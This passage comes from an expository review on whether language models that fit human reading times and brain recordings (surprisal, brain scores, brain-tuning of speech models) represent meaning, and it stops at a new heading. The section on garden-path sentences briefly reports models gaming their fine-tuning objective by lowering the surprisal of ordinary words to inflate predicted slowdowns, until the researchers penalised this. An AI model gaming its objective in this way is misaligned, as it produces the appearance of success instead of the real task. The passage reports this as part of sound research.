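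Rare words seem to cause part of the problem. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026), earlier work found that larger models predict rare words far better than people can, and so underestimate how long readers spend on names. The same models overestimate the time spent on function words such as "of". *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the explanation that large models have already seen the test passages in training.

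Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect the statistics of very short word sequences. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability by counting how often it follows the previous $n-1$ words. A bigram model uses only one previous word, and a unigram model uses only the word's own frequency. With counts from up to trillions of tokens, unigram and bigram surprisal correlated best with most reading times in Provo, and surprisal from longer sequences did progressively worse.

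Michaelov and Levy tracked neural models through training. Such models first make predictions similar to those of unigram counts, then bigram counts, and later learn longer patterns. In three model families and two eye-tracking corpora, a model's surprisals matched gaze durations best at about the point in training when those surprisals were most similar to bigram surprisals. Over training, the match to gaze durations and the similarity to bigram surprisals had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99.

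The researchers suggest that the eyes move too soon for anything more elaborate. Readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to plan that movement first. The researchers estimate that this planning starts no later than 450 milliseconds after the eyes landed on the previous word, when the brain may still be working out what that word means.

This is good evidence that reading times and bigram statistics are correlated, but the correlations do not control for word length or frequency. Frequent words are usually short, so part of the success of unigram and bigram counts may come from information that a standard regression already includes. Two curves that rise and fall at the same stage of training will also correlate strongly, regardless of the cause. The best neural models correlated slightly better with reading times than the raw counts did, so they captured something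 the counts missed. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that people use only short sequences.

### Making models less superhuman

Oh and Linzen blame the models' superhuman memory instead. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, whereas an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12. A large model can therefore complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", a fact many readers never knew or have forgotten. It can also retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier, while a reader of a long Russian novel may lose track of the characters.

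Oh and Linzen recommend training on amounts of text closer to what people encounter, removing facts that most readers don't know, and using model designs that gradually lose information about earlier words. Some evidence supports these recommendations, but they call it observational and preliminary because most reading data come from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. In one study they cite, training on biology and physics textbooks improved predictions for readers with that expertise, but too much of this training made the predictions worse.

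Experiments that weaken a model's memory have given mixed results. Several found that favouring recent words improved the fit to human reading times. But in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) gave transformers a memory that fades as people's does, and the models learned language better but predicted reading times worse. So a change that seems more human doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting how people read, and how the memory fades may matter a great deal.

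Another possibility is that large models make more human-like predictions in their intermediate layers than in their last. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) describe a 2025 comparison of 30 models in which surprisals from intermediate layers fitted human reading data better than those from the last layer. In their own data, people spent longer on words for which a model settled on its prediction in later layers, even when the final surprisals were equal. Accounting for this improved the fit to reading times by a tiny amount, 0.00026 nats per word, and the improvement varied across the eight corpora.

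Whatever its cause, the reversal makes sense because the two goals require different probabilities. Next-token loss is lowest when a model gives each word a probability equal to the share of writers who use it. The fit to reading times should be best when the model's probabilities match what readers expect. Suppose 99% of texts continue the Elvis sentence with "Tupelo", but readers give it a probability of 5%. At 5 milliseconds per bit, a model that matches the writers predicts a reading time about 22 milliseconds too short. A model that matches the readers predicts the right time, but its next-token loss on that word is 3.0 nats instead of 0.01.

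### Reverse-Engineering the Reader

Kiegeland and colleagues asked whether training could bring a model's surprisals closer to readers' expectations. Their method builds the regression into the objective. Let $\psi$ be the list of reading times for $N$ words, and let $X_\theta$ be a table with one row per word, containing the word's surprisal under the model, its unigram surprisal and its length. The reward is minus the error of the best regression on these predictors:

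$$r(\theta) = -\min_{\beta} \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert \psi - X_\theta\,\beta \rVert^2.$$

The coefficients $\beta$ complicate training, because the best coefficients change whenever the model's surprisals do. The paper names implicit differentiation as its way of handling this. The best coefficients $\beta^*$ satisfy

$$(X_\theta^\top X_\theta + \rho I)\,\beta^* = X_\theta^\top \psi,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\rho$ is a tiny number that guarantees a solution. If a small change in the model changes the table by $dX$, both sides of this equation must still match, which determines the change in the coefficients:

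$$(X_\theta^\top X_\theta + \rho I)\,d\beta^* = dX^\top(\psi - X_\theta\beta^*) - X_\theta^\top\, dX\,\beta^*.$$

For a linear regression one can also solve for $\beta^*$ outright, and Kiegeland and colleagues put that solution straight into the reward. The gradient then turns out to be simple. Since $\beta^*$ already minimises the error, small changes in it have almost no effect on the reward, leaving

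$$\nabla_\theta\, r \approx \frac{2}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\psi_n - \hat\psi_n)\,\beta_s\,\nabla_\theta\, s_n.$$

Here $\hat\psi_n$ is the predicted time for word $n$, $s_n$ is its surprisal and $\beta_s$ is the coefficient on surprisal. In the example above, readers spent 240 milliseconds on "protection" and the regression predicted 210. If $\beta_s$ is positive, training therefore raises the word's surprisal, which makes "protection" less probable. Next-token training would always make it more probable, because it is the word in the text.

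To keep the model close to its starting point $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the full objective subtracts a penalty:

$$J(\theta) = r(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\big)\big].$$

The average runs over contexts $c$. The penalty grows fastest when the new model gives very little probability to words that were likely under the original. Kiegeland and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 500. The upper values are large because the reward is in squared milliseconds.

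They fine-tuned three GPT-2 models, with 117 to 762 million parameters, on gaze durations from three English corpora. Dundee has 10 people reading newspaper articles, Provo has 84 people reading short passages, and ZuCo has up to 18 people reading film reviews and sentences from Wikipedia. The training sets ranged from about 1,100 words for Provo to 21,000 for Dundee. The table shows the gain in log-likelihood on new text, in hundredths of a nat per word, before and after fine-tuning without the penalty.

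| Training and test corpus | Smallest GPT-2 | Largest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dundee, tested on Dundee | 0.78 → 1.11 | 0.63 → 0.98 |
| Provo, tested on Provo | 2.14 → 2.67 | 1.67 → 2.43 |
| ZuCo, tested on ZuCo | 1.41 → 2.26 | 1.17 → 2.12 |
| Provo, tested on Dundee | 0.78 → 1.01 | 0.63 → 0.78 |
| ZuCo, tested on Provo | 2.14 → 2.18 | 1.67 → 1.71 |

The largest improvement was 81%, for the largest model on ZuCo. By the conversion above, this means that surprisal accounts for about 4% of the remaining variance instead of 2%.

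The figures are also somewhat too high. Kiegeland and colleagues evaluated each model on the test data every 50 steps and reported the best result, so a chance fluctuation could count as an improvement. When they repeated the training with random numbers in place of reading times, the best results still improved by up to 9%. For the largest model trained on ZuCo and tested on Provo, random numbers produced a 2.4% improvement and real reading times 2.1%. Most of the other improvements are well above those from random numbers, especially when the training and test text came from the same corpus.

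As the models fitted reading times better, they generally became worse at predicting text. They also did slightly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and at supplying the last word of a story. Earlier studies had found that eye-tracking data could help models with language tasks, but these results showed no such benefit. The penalty reduced both the harm to text prediction and the improvement in fit. With $\lambda = 500$, fit improved by between 3% and 41%. The models' own writing became repetitive even with the penalty. In text from the smallest GPT-2, the share of distinct words fell from 83% to 72% after training on Provo without the penalty, and to 70% with it.

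Kiegeland and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence for the trade-off between predicting readers and predicting text. That may be too strong, because the reward contains no next-token term, so training on any small set of numbers could damage text prediction. To help separate the two explanations, one could fine-tune with the same reading times shuffled among the words and compare the rise in perplexity.

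### Sentences that mislead the reader

A later experiment suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", readers usually think the girl is feeding the lamb until they reach "remained" and realize that somebody fed the lamb to her. Sentences like this, called garden-path sentences, slow readers down sharply. Surprisal from ordinary language models predicts only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown, which led some researchers to conclude that surprisal theory cannot explain the effect.

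Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, considered another possibility, that the theory is right and the models' probabilities are wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with a version of Kiegeland and colleagues' method, using a dataset with 24 pairs of sentences for each of three garden-path constructions. In each of 23 runs, they held out one pair per construction for testing. They trained on the remaining pairs, excluding any that had the same misleading verbs as the test sentences or the same words around the point of surprise.

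In preliminary runs, the models exploited the training objective by lowering the surprisal of ordinary words. This made the regression assign more milliseconds to each bit, which inflated the predicted slowdown at the critical word. The researchers prevented this by penalising changes in the regression coefficients. With this penalty, the models captured the slowdown in new sentences, and models trained on one construction also captured it in the others. The fit to natural reading also improved, and the models kept their general language abilities.

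So training a model to predict readers better does not always make it worse at predicting text. The result also makes surprisal theory harder to refute, as Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge. If fine-tuning can produce a model whose surprisals match reading times that existing models fit badly, the poor fit of those models is weak evidence against the theory. However, the same training did not account for difficulties that psychologists usually attribute to memory.

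### Effort or meaning

Levy gave a reason why surprisal might have something to do with understanding. Let $T$ be the possible structures of a sentence, including its words. Then

$$-\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(T \mid w_{\le t})\,\|\,p(T \mid w_{<t})\big),$$

where $w_{<t}$ stands for the words before $w_t$ and $w_{\le t}$ includes $w_t$ itself. The surprisal of a word is therefore the size of the change it makes to a reader's beliefs about the sentence. If those beliefs include who did what to whom, a slow reading time can reflect a change in interpretation.

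But reading time reflects only the size of the change. After "the water was too", a reader may expect "hot" and "cold" equally, and surprisal theory predicts that both will be equally hard to process, although they mean opposite things. "Doctor" and "physician" mean much the same, but "physician" is rarer and will usually take longer to read. A training target for meaning has to place "doctor" and "physician" close together and "hot" and "cold" far apart, and reading times tend to do the reverse.

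Like the next-token loss, the reading-time objective depends only on the probability of the word in the text, so a model gets no credit for expecting a synonym. Oh and Linzen suggest a loss based on distances between word vectors instead, because human expectations seem to spread over words with related meanings. But such a loss would get its information about meaning from the vectors, and reading times could only test whether the resulting expectations are more like people's.

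The success of n-gram counts is another problem for the second step of the four-step argument, the claim that a model can predict people well only by representing meaning. A bigram model does not represent who bit whom in "the dog bit the man", yet its surprisals correlate with gaze durations almost as well as those of the best neural models. Garden-path sentences are a better test because readers have to revise their interpretation. Even there, a long pause at "remained" may show that readers had misunderstood the sentence, but it does not show whether they now understand that the girl gave the food or received it.

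## Training on brain recordings

Brain recordings might contain information about what a sentence means to the reader as well as how hard it is to process, because scanners give tens of thousands of numbers every couple of seconds, while reading times give only one per word. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain (voxels). Blood flow lags behind neural activity by several seconds, so each image mixes the responses to many words. Two faster methods are electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes on the surface of the brain, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head.

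### Encoding models and brain scores

To compare a language model with a brain, researchers give both the same text. For each moment $t$ they take the vector $x_t$ that the model produces at one of its layers. For each voxel $v$ they then look for weights $w_v$ that turn this vector into the measured activity $y_{v,t}$:

$$\min_{w_v} \sum_t (y_{v,t} - w_v \cdot x_t)^2 + \alpha \lVert w_v \rVert^2.$$

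The second term keeps the weights small, which matters because $x_t$ can have more entries than there are time points in the recording. The fitted formula is called an encoding model. Its brain score is either the correlation between predicted and measured activity or the share of variance predicted, computed on recordings not used for fitting. Many studies divide the score by a noise ceiling, which they estimate by playing the same story to a participant several times and measuring how much of the response repeats. The language model stays fixed, so a high score means only that a linear formula can predict the brain activity from the model's representations.

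In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues computed brain scores for 43 models on three sets of recordings. GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored highest, and on one dataset it predicted all the variance that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at next-word prediction also tended to have higher brain scores. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain's language system may itself be optimised to predict the next word. If so, next-token training would already lead models to represent language more as the brain does, and training on recordings might add little. Untrained networks with random parameters also scored well, which led to speculation that the transformer design is inherently brain-like.

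### High scores without language

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same recordings. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the scanner took one image after each sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues had randomly split the sentences between training and test sets. But brain activity drifts slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar images whatever they mean. If a voxel was unusually active for the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage, it was probably also unusually active for the third. A regression can exploit this if its inputs reveal which sentences come from the same passage.

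To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contains no language. It gives each passage its own pattern of numbers, with similar values for neighbouring sentences. With the random division, it beat GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. The researchers then put each whole passage in either the training or the test set, with the following results.

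| Predictors | Variance predicted, experiment 1 | Variance predicted, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| The same, with word embeddings | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Best combination that includes GPT2-XL | 3.2% | 4.5% |

These figures are not adjusted for noise, so even a perfect model would score well below 100%. The word embeddings are static, so a word has the same vector in every sentence, and adding them up ignores word order. Even so, they beat GPT2-XL in the second experiment when combined with length and position.

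Length and position alone accounted for at least 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained. The untrained network encodes sentence length by accident, because one of its operations gives every token's vector a slightly positive average, so the sum over a long sentence is larger. In the ECoG dataset, a word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82% of the variance that the trained model explained. In the third dataset, where people listened to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

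This removes most of the support that these three datasets gave to the 2021 claim. It does not discredit brain scores in general, because the datasets are small, and Feghhi and colleagues grant that context may explain more in recordings with many hours per person. Static word embeddings also carry a good deal of meaning, but their sum does not record who did what to whom, so a brain score that the sum can match is not evidence that a model represents those relations.

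### Shared prediction or shared features

Even a high score that survived these controls would not show that the brain predicts words. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argue in *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?* that a model has to learn about topics, word classes, syntax and much else to predict text well. Brain responses depend on many of the same things, so the model's representations would fit those responses even if the brain never predicted a word. They also found that the representations within a language model that best predicted upcoming words were not the ones that best predicted brain responses.

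Other evidence that the brain, like a language model, predicts upcoming words comes from recordings in which a word's embedding predicts brain activity from before the person heard the word. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) concludes that this does not show that the brain activates the word in advance. Neighbouring words in a text are related, so the brain's response to the current word can correlate with the embedding of the next one.

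The feature account can also explain two trends that seem to conflict. Larger models predict brain activity better when researchers use their vectors, but worse when researchers use only their surprisal, as with reading times. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* found this decline across 17 models, in data from 78 people listening to stories and in the passages that Feghhi and colleagues analysed. In the second dataset, the decline was no longer significant once the researchers averaged the responses over participants. Surprisal is a single number, whereas a regression on a long vector can use the features that help and ignore the rest. A larger model can therefore have more useful features even if its predictions are less human-like.

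Merlin and Toneva (2022) ran a more direct test in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, using small GPT-2 models and fMRI from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Scrambling the words in a model's input preserves each word's own meaning but disrupts how the words combine, and it lowers both next-word prediction and the brain score. The researchers fine-tuned each model on other parts of the chapter, stopping when scrambling reduced its next-word prediction by about as much as it had before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, scrambling reduced the brain score by more than it had before in two language regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. The researchers infer that something besides word meanings and next-word prediction contributes to the brain score, perhaps information about how words combine. This inference assumes that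 brain scores rise linearly with next-word prediction, but the two had a correlation of only 0.61 in their data.

How much credit to give a brain score remains disputed. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) reports that the features that predict the brain are general ones, not peculiarities of the model, and sees a deeper correspondence than the scores alone imply. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that prediction scores are not enough. In Jia's scheme, a model has to pass four tests:

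- It must predict new recordings better than simple features do, and better than spoiled versions of its own vectors, for example ones shifted in time.
- Its pattern of scores across brain areas must resemble the pattern between one brain and another.
- Removing a particular kind of information from the model must harm prediction where theory says it should.
- The result must come reasonably close to the reliability of the brain recordings.

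None of the 146 combined comparisons passed any of the tests, although an artificial signal that Jia planted in the data passed all four. The standard is sensible, but the negative result is weak evidence about language models. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the prediction test had a positive correlation even before the controls, so there were few positive results for the controls to explain away. When Jia replaced the model with real brain recordings, the recordings passed the second test in one dataset and failed it in another. Jia did not run the first or third test on them.

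### Who did what to whom in the brain

Ordinary stories make it hard to separate the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words, because sentences about different events usually contain different words. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, *eLife*, 2026) used 108 sentences designed to separate the two. The sentences form six families, one of which begins with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add details or replace a word, and others swap the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

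Thirty people read each sentence up to four times in a 7-tesla scanner. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the brain patterns with each model. Every model correlated positively with the brain data over all 5,778 sentence pairs, since most pairs share few words and are easy to tell apart. The table covers the 918 pairs within families and uses brain similarities from the language network. It also gives each model's correlation with similarity ratings by a separate group of 502 people.

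| Model of sentence meaning | Correlation with brain similarity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformer embeddings, average of five models | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate embedding for each role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative correlations arise because swapped sentences share most of their words, so averaged word embeddings place them close together while the brain patterns differ. The model with a separate embedding for each role compares agent with agent and verb with verb, so it keeps swapped sentences apart. It fits the brain data best, though its correlation is tiny (0.070). Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and structure as the brain does.

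This conclusion is limited because the study reduced each transformer's representation of a sentence to one vector and measured the angle between vectors, which can hide information the model has. The role-based model itself relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how similar two sentences were, its answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.838, better than any model in the table. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in four other models. The overall similarity of two sentence representations did not reflect who was the agent, but some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracked this reliably.

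People's ratings of sentence similarity had almost no correlation with the brain similarities within families. The ratings were highly reliable, so noise in them does not explain this. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed too much, since raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. Long sentences also produced similar brain patterns regardless of meaning, though the main results held after a correction for this. The mismatch with people's ratings is a serious problem for training, because a model that learned to reproduce these brain similarities would not necessarily come closer to what people mean when they call two sentences similar.

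### How brain-tuning works

Training an encoding model adjusts only the weights $w_v$ to reduce the error in predicting brain activity, while brain-tuning also adjusts the language model. Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, tried this with BERT, a text model that learns by filling in hidden words. They added a linear layer to BERT's output and trained the combined model on fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading. The tuned BERT predicted brain activity better and did about as well as before on standard language tasks.

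In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tuned three speech models, which process sound instead of text. The models were Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper, with about 90 million parameters each. Earlier work had found that speech models fit the brain's language regions mostly through low-level properties of the sound, which left more room for improvement.

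1. Eight people listened to 27 stories from the *Moth Radio Hour* in a scanner, 6.4 hours per person. With one image every two seconds, this gave 11,543 images each.
2. The researchers paired each image with the sound that preceded it, allowing 10 seconds for the response of the blood.
3. They kept only voxels whose responses were reasonably repeatable, between 30,000 and 50,000 per person. Most lay in the late language regions, which process words and sentences, and the rest in the auditory cortex.
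4. They averaged the model's output vectors for a stretch of sound $a_t$ into one vector $\bar h_\theta(a_t)$, added a linear layer $W$ to predict the image $y_t$, and minimised the squared error

$$L_{\mathrm{brain}}(\theta, W) = \sum_t \lVert y_t - W\,\bar h_\theta(a_t) \rVert^2.$$

5. Training changed $W$ and the model's 12 transformer layers, but not the early part that turns the sound wave into vectors. Each participant got a separate model, with 24 stories for training, two for deciding when to stop and one for testing.

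The loss contains no term from the model's original training, so only the small learning rate and early stopping keep the model near its starting point. The researchers trained other copies on different targets to find out what the recordings contributed.

| Training target | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| Brain responses to other parts of the stories | Would any brain data do? |
| The original speech objective, on the same stories | Is hearing the stories enough? |
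| Vectors from a larger speech model | Would any rich target do? |
| Vectors from the text models GPT-2 and Llama 2 | Which tasks benefit from knowledge of text? |

### Effects on brain fit

Brain-tuning raised the brain scores of Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in the late language regions by about 30% on the held-out story. Whisper did not improve significantly there, and none of the models improved significantly in the primary auditory cortex. Training on mismatched brain responses or on the larger speech model's vectors lowered the scores.

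Moussa and colleagues also tested how much of the fit came from sound. They predicted each model's vectors from low-level features, such as the energy at each frequency and the sequence of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language). They then subtracted the prediction and computed the brain score again. In all three models, this lowered the score in the language regions less after brain-tuning than before it, so the better fit does not come mainly from those features.

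*Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) again used one model per participant, because the number of usable voxels differs from person to person. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) avoided this problem by mapping the brains onto a common surface. It trained one model on three people, with about 16 hours of recordings each, using low-rank adaptation that added only 0.6% to the number of parameters. For new people, the tuned model matched the original model's best score with a fifth of the recordings and scored up to 50% higher with all of them. Tuning also improved predictions for 16 other people who had listened to a different story.

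*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that tuning a model on fMRI also improves its predictions of electrical activity in the brain. So brain-tuning teaches a model something about how people respond to speech that is not specific to one listener, one story or one kind of recording.

### Whether the gain comes from meaning

Moussa and colleagues tested their tuned models on six tasks and report improvements on all except recognising emotions, where the results were mixed. They attribute the improvements to better semantic understanding, but the two tasks with the largest gains make that doubtful. One is to identify which of 39 phonemes occur in a clip. The other is to sort recordings into three types of sentence, which the designers of the test material wrote to bring out dialects or to cover combinations of sounds. One type consists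 of two sentences that every speaker reads, so a model can identify it by recognising those two.

The researchers count both tasks as semantic because training on vectors from text models also helped with them. But these vectors also record which words occur, and anyone who knows the words can work out the phonemes. In a more convincing test of meaning, the model chooses among 46 actions for a spoken command, such as setting an alarm after "Wake me up at eight o'clock". Brain-tuning helped there, but the vectors from text models did not bring a comparable gain, which is odd if the task depends on meaning. In the later layers, brain-tuning also narrowed the gap between how far a word is from its synonyms and how far it is from words that only sound similar, which is some evidence of a shift towards word meaning.

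The control with mismatched recordings shows that the recordings must match the story, but it doesn't show which information in them helps. Mismatching breaks the link between the brain activity and the story's meaning, but also the link to loudness, speaking rate and word frequency. A stricter control would use artificial recordings generated from speaking rate, sentence length and static word embeddings. If a model tuned on those did equally well on the tasks, the gain would not depend on how words combine. None of the six tasks requires a model to tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", and the recordings are poorly suited to teaching that distinction. At 150 words a minute, a two-second image spans about five words, so either sentence would fit in a single image.

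The comparison with text models matters most for the fourth step of the argument, which requires training on a human target to handle meaning better than next-token training does. On the two tasks with the largest gains, Wav2vec 2.0 did slightly better with Llama 2's vectors as its target than with brain recordings. Moussa and Toneva found that their model, trained on far more recordings, matched the one trained on Llama 2's vectors but did not outperform it. Llama 2 learned by predicting the next token, and a computer can produce its vectors for any amount of text, whereas every hour of brain data requires a person in a scanner.

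At the same speaking rate, 6.4 hours of stories contain about 58,000 words, whereas large language models train on trillions of tokens. Each brain image supplies thousands of values, but they are noisy and carry heavily overlapping information. Surprisingly, even this small sample changed the speech models, and the gains grew with more recordings. The gains were smaller for larger speech models, which suggests that the recordings mostly supply what small models lack.

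There is less evidence for text models. *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* claims in its title the kind of benefit that the BERT study did not find. A review by Xie and Alanwar (2026), *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cites a study in which fMRI signals improved a model's reasoning. A text model already has most of what Llama 2 could teach a speech model, so brain recordings would help only if they contained something about meaning that text does not. Testing this would require tuning one copy of a text model to match brain recordings and another to match the vectors of a stronger text model, with the same stories and number of training steps.

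## From accurate prediction to represented meaning

A model may predict people well because it represents what words mean to them, or because it relies on simpler patterns. The second step of the four-step argument rules out the simpler explanation. The strongest version of this step rests on the variety of the predictions. Word frequency helps to predict reading times, and people's tendency to repeat choices helps to predict button presses, but neither helps much to predict where people expect Ana to look for her keys. The wider and less familiar the range of responses a model predicts, the less likely it is to be succeeding without representing meaning.

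The conceptual role view makes this claim testable. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that a model's internal states distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" and that the difference changes its predictions wherever it matters who bit whom. Let $D$ be its success at prediction. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(\neg M \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(D \mid \neg M)} \cdot \frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)}.$$

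Suppose a model with $M$ would succeed on ten kinds of task, while a model without it has a 50% chance of finding a shortcut for each. If the shortcuts are independent, success on all ten multiplies the odds of $M$ by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If one shortcut works for all ten, the same success multiplies the odds by only 2. The strength of the evidence for $M$ therefore depends more on how different the shortcuts are than on the number of tasks.

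*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) credits Centaur with transferring "behavioral regularities across tasks". But a regularity such as people repeating choices that were rewarded would transfer to many tasks even if the model didn't understand what the tasks were about.

### A model that only repeats

Take an experiment with two slot machines, J and F, in which participants repeat their last choice 85% of the time. A model that knows only this has an average loss of

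$$-0.85 \ln 0.85 - 0.15 \ln 0.15 \approx 0.42$$

nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing. It has no information about machines, payouts or what participants want. The participants may repeat themselves because they have understood the task, found the better machine and stayed with it. The model then profits from their understanding without having any of its own.

One new trial would expose it. A participant who has just chosen J reads, "J pays nothing from now on, and F pays as before." Almost everyone who understands this will switch to F, but the model still gives J a probability of 85%. If 95% of participants switch, the model's average loss on that trial is 1.81, far worse than guessing. A model that gave F a probability of 95% would have a loss of 0.20.

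The experiment also needs a version of the sentence with J and F swapped, after which participants should stay with J. Without this version, a model that predicts a switch after any announcement would pass. Averaging the loss over a whole session would hide the failure, because one such trial in a hundred raises the repeating model's loss only from 0.423 to 0.437.

An announcement is a clearer test than the silent payout swap Namazova and colleagues used, because people need several trials to notice a silent swap and some notice it later than others.

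### Affirming the consequent

The inference from prediction to meaning also has a problem of logical form. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, reconstruct how researchers often argue from neural networks to the mind:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with such data.
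3. So this model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think nobody really believes the first premise. The plausible premise is the converse, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. Using that premise and an observed correlation to conclude that the model does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Guest and Martin argue that the way researchers treat failures is evidence that they don't believe the first premise. Changing a few pixels, in a way no person would notice, can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Anyone who believed that a good fit to human data implies human-like vision would have to conclude that the fit was not good after all. Researchers usually conclude instead that the model needs some adjustment.

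A defender of the second step can give up the claim to logical proof and argue only that success raises the probability of $M$, as in the formula above. Most scientific evidence works this way. Guest and Martin accept that a word like "may" can make the argument probabilistic, but they want researchers to state the direction of the conditional explicitly.

However, the probabilistic version also requires failures to count against $M$. If somebody gives $M$ a probability of 50%, expects the model to succeed with probability 60%, and would move to 80% if it did, then a failure must take them down to 5% so that the probabilities average back to 50%. Bowers and colleagues similarly complain that researchers who study neural networks as models of human vision emphasise successful predictions and downplay failures.

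### Different mechanisms, same predictions

Guest and Martin also describe two mantelpiece clocks that look identical from outside, one run by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both tell the time, but studying the chip teaches you nothing about the cogs. Philosophers call it multiple realisability when very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A model that predicts people perfectly may therefore work nothing like a person.

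This objection is strong against treating a language model as a theory of the brain, but weaker against the second step. Both clocks contain something that keeps track of the time, and anyone who found them right at every hour for a year would be justified in thinking so. Similarly, a model could represent who bit whom using a mechanism that no brain uses.

A model that reads a participant's earlier choices may predict the next one accurately without understanding the task, because those choices already reflect the participant's own understanding of it. Researchers can check for this by, for instance, testing the model on the first choice of a session, when there are no earlier choices to read.

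### Shared causes

Two things can also correlate because a third influences both. If word frequency correlates at 0.8 with a model's surprisal and at 0.6 with reading time, and nothing else connects surprisal and reading time, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to brain data. Centaur was fine-tuned on human choices, and its internal activity predicted people's brain activity in a decision task better than Llama's did. Orr and colleagues argue that the task must affect both the brain and the model, so the correlation may reflect only what the task requires. They also note that the analysis fits a separate regression for each person and brain region, which makes the connection between model and brain very indirect.

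An experiment in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how easily such correlations arise. Da Pelo and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to state the activity of 14 brain regions at each decision in the same task, and included an example activity pattern in the instructions. Answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the recorded patterns at 0.93 on average, though their magnitudes were well off. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have reproduced the example. If some regions are always more active than others, one fixed pattern can correlate highly with brain activity on every trial without carrying information about any particular trial.

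Meaning would itself be a shared cause. If people and a model both respond to who bit whom, their responses will correlate for the reason the second step requires. To isolate meaning, experimenters have to control for the other shared causes. They can compare words of equal frequency, or add sentence length and position to the regression, as Feghhi and colleagues did when they reanalyzed brain scores. These controls work only for causes that somebody has thought of. Rearranging the same words to describe a different event removes many causes at once, including any that depend only on which words occur.

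### Information that the model does not use

Researchers often support claims about what a model represents by decoding information from its activity, as with the probes for beliefs. But successful decoding shows only that the information is available to someone with the probe, not that the model uses it. A scientist can read past droughts from a tree's rings, but the tree does not use that record to time its growth. Similarly, a probe may be able to decode the number of letters in a sentence from a model's activity even if none of the model's predictions depend on that number.

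Guest and Martin discuss such a case from vision research. A linear formula had reconstructed recognisable features of images, and the researchers inferred that a network's internal space represents properties that brain activity also represents. Guest and Martin see this as another inference from a correlation to a claim about what a system represents.

Predictions of behaviour are better evidence here than decoding. If a model's predictions about who needs a bandage change correctly when only the biter and the bitten swap places, the model must use information about the roles somewhere. This test doesn't show where the information is or what form it takes. Changing the internal state directly, as in the experiments on belief probes, can help show this.

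### When people are wrong

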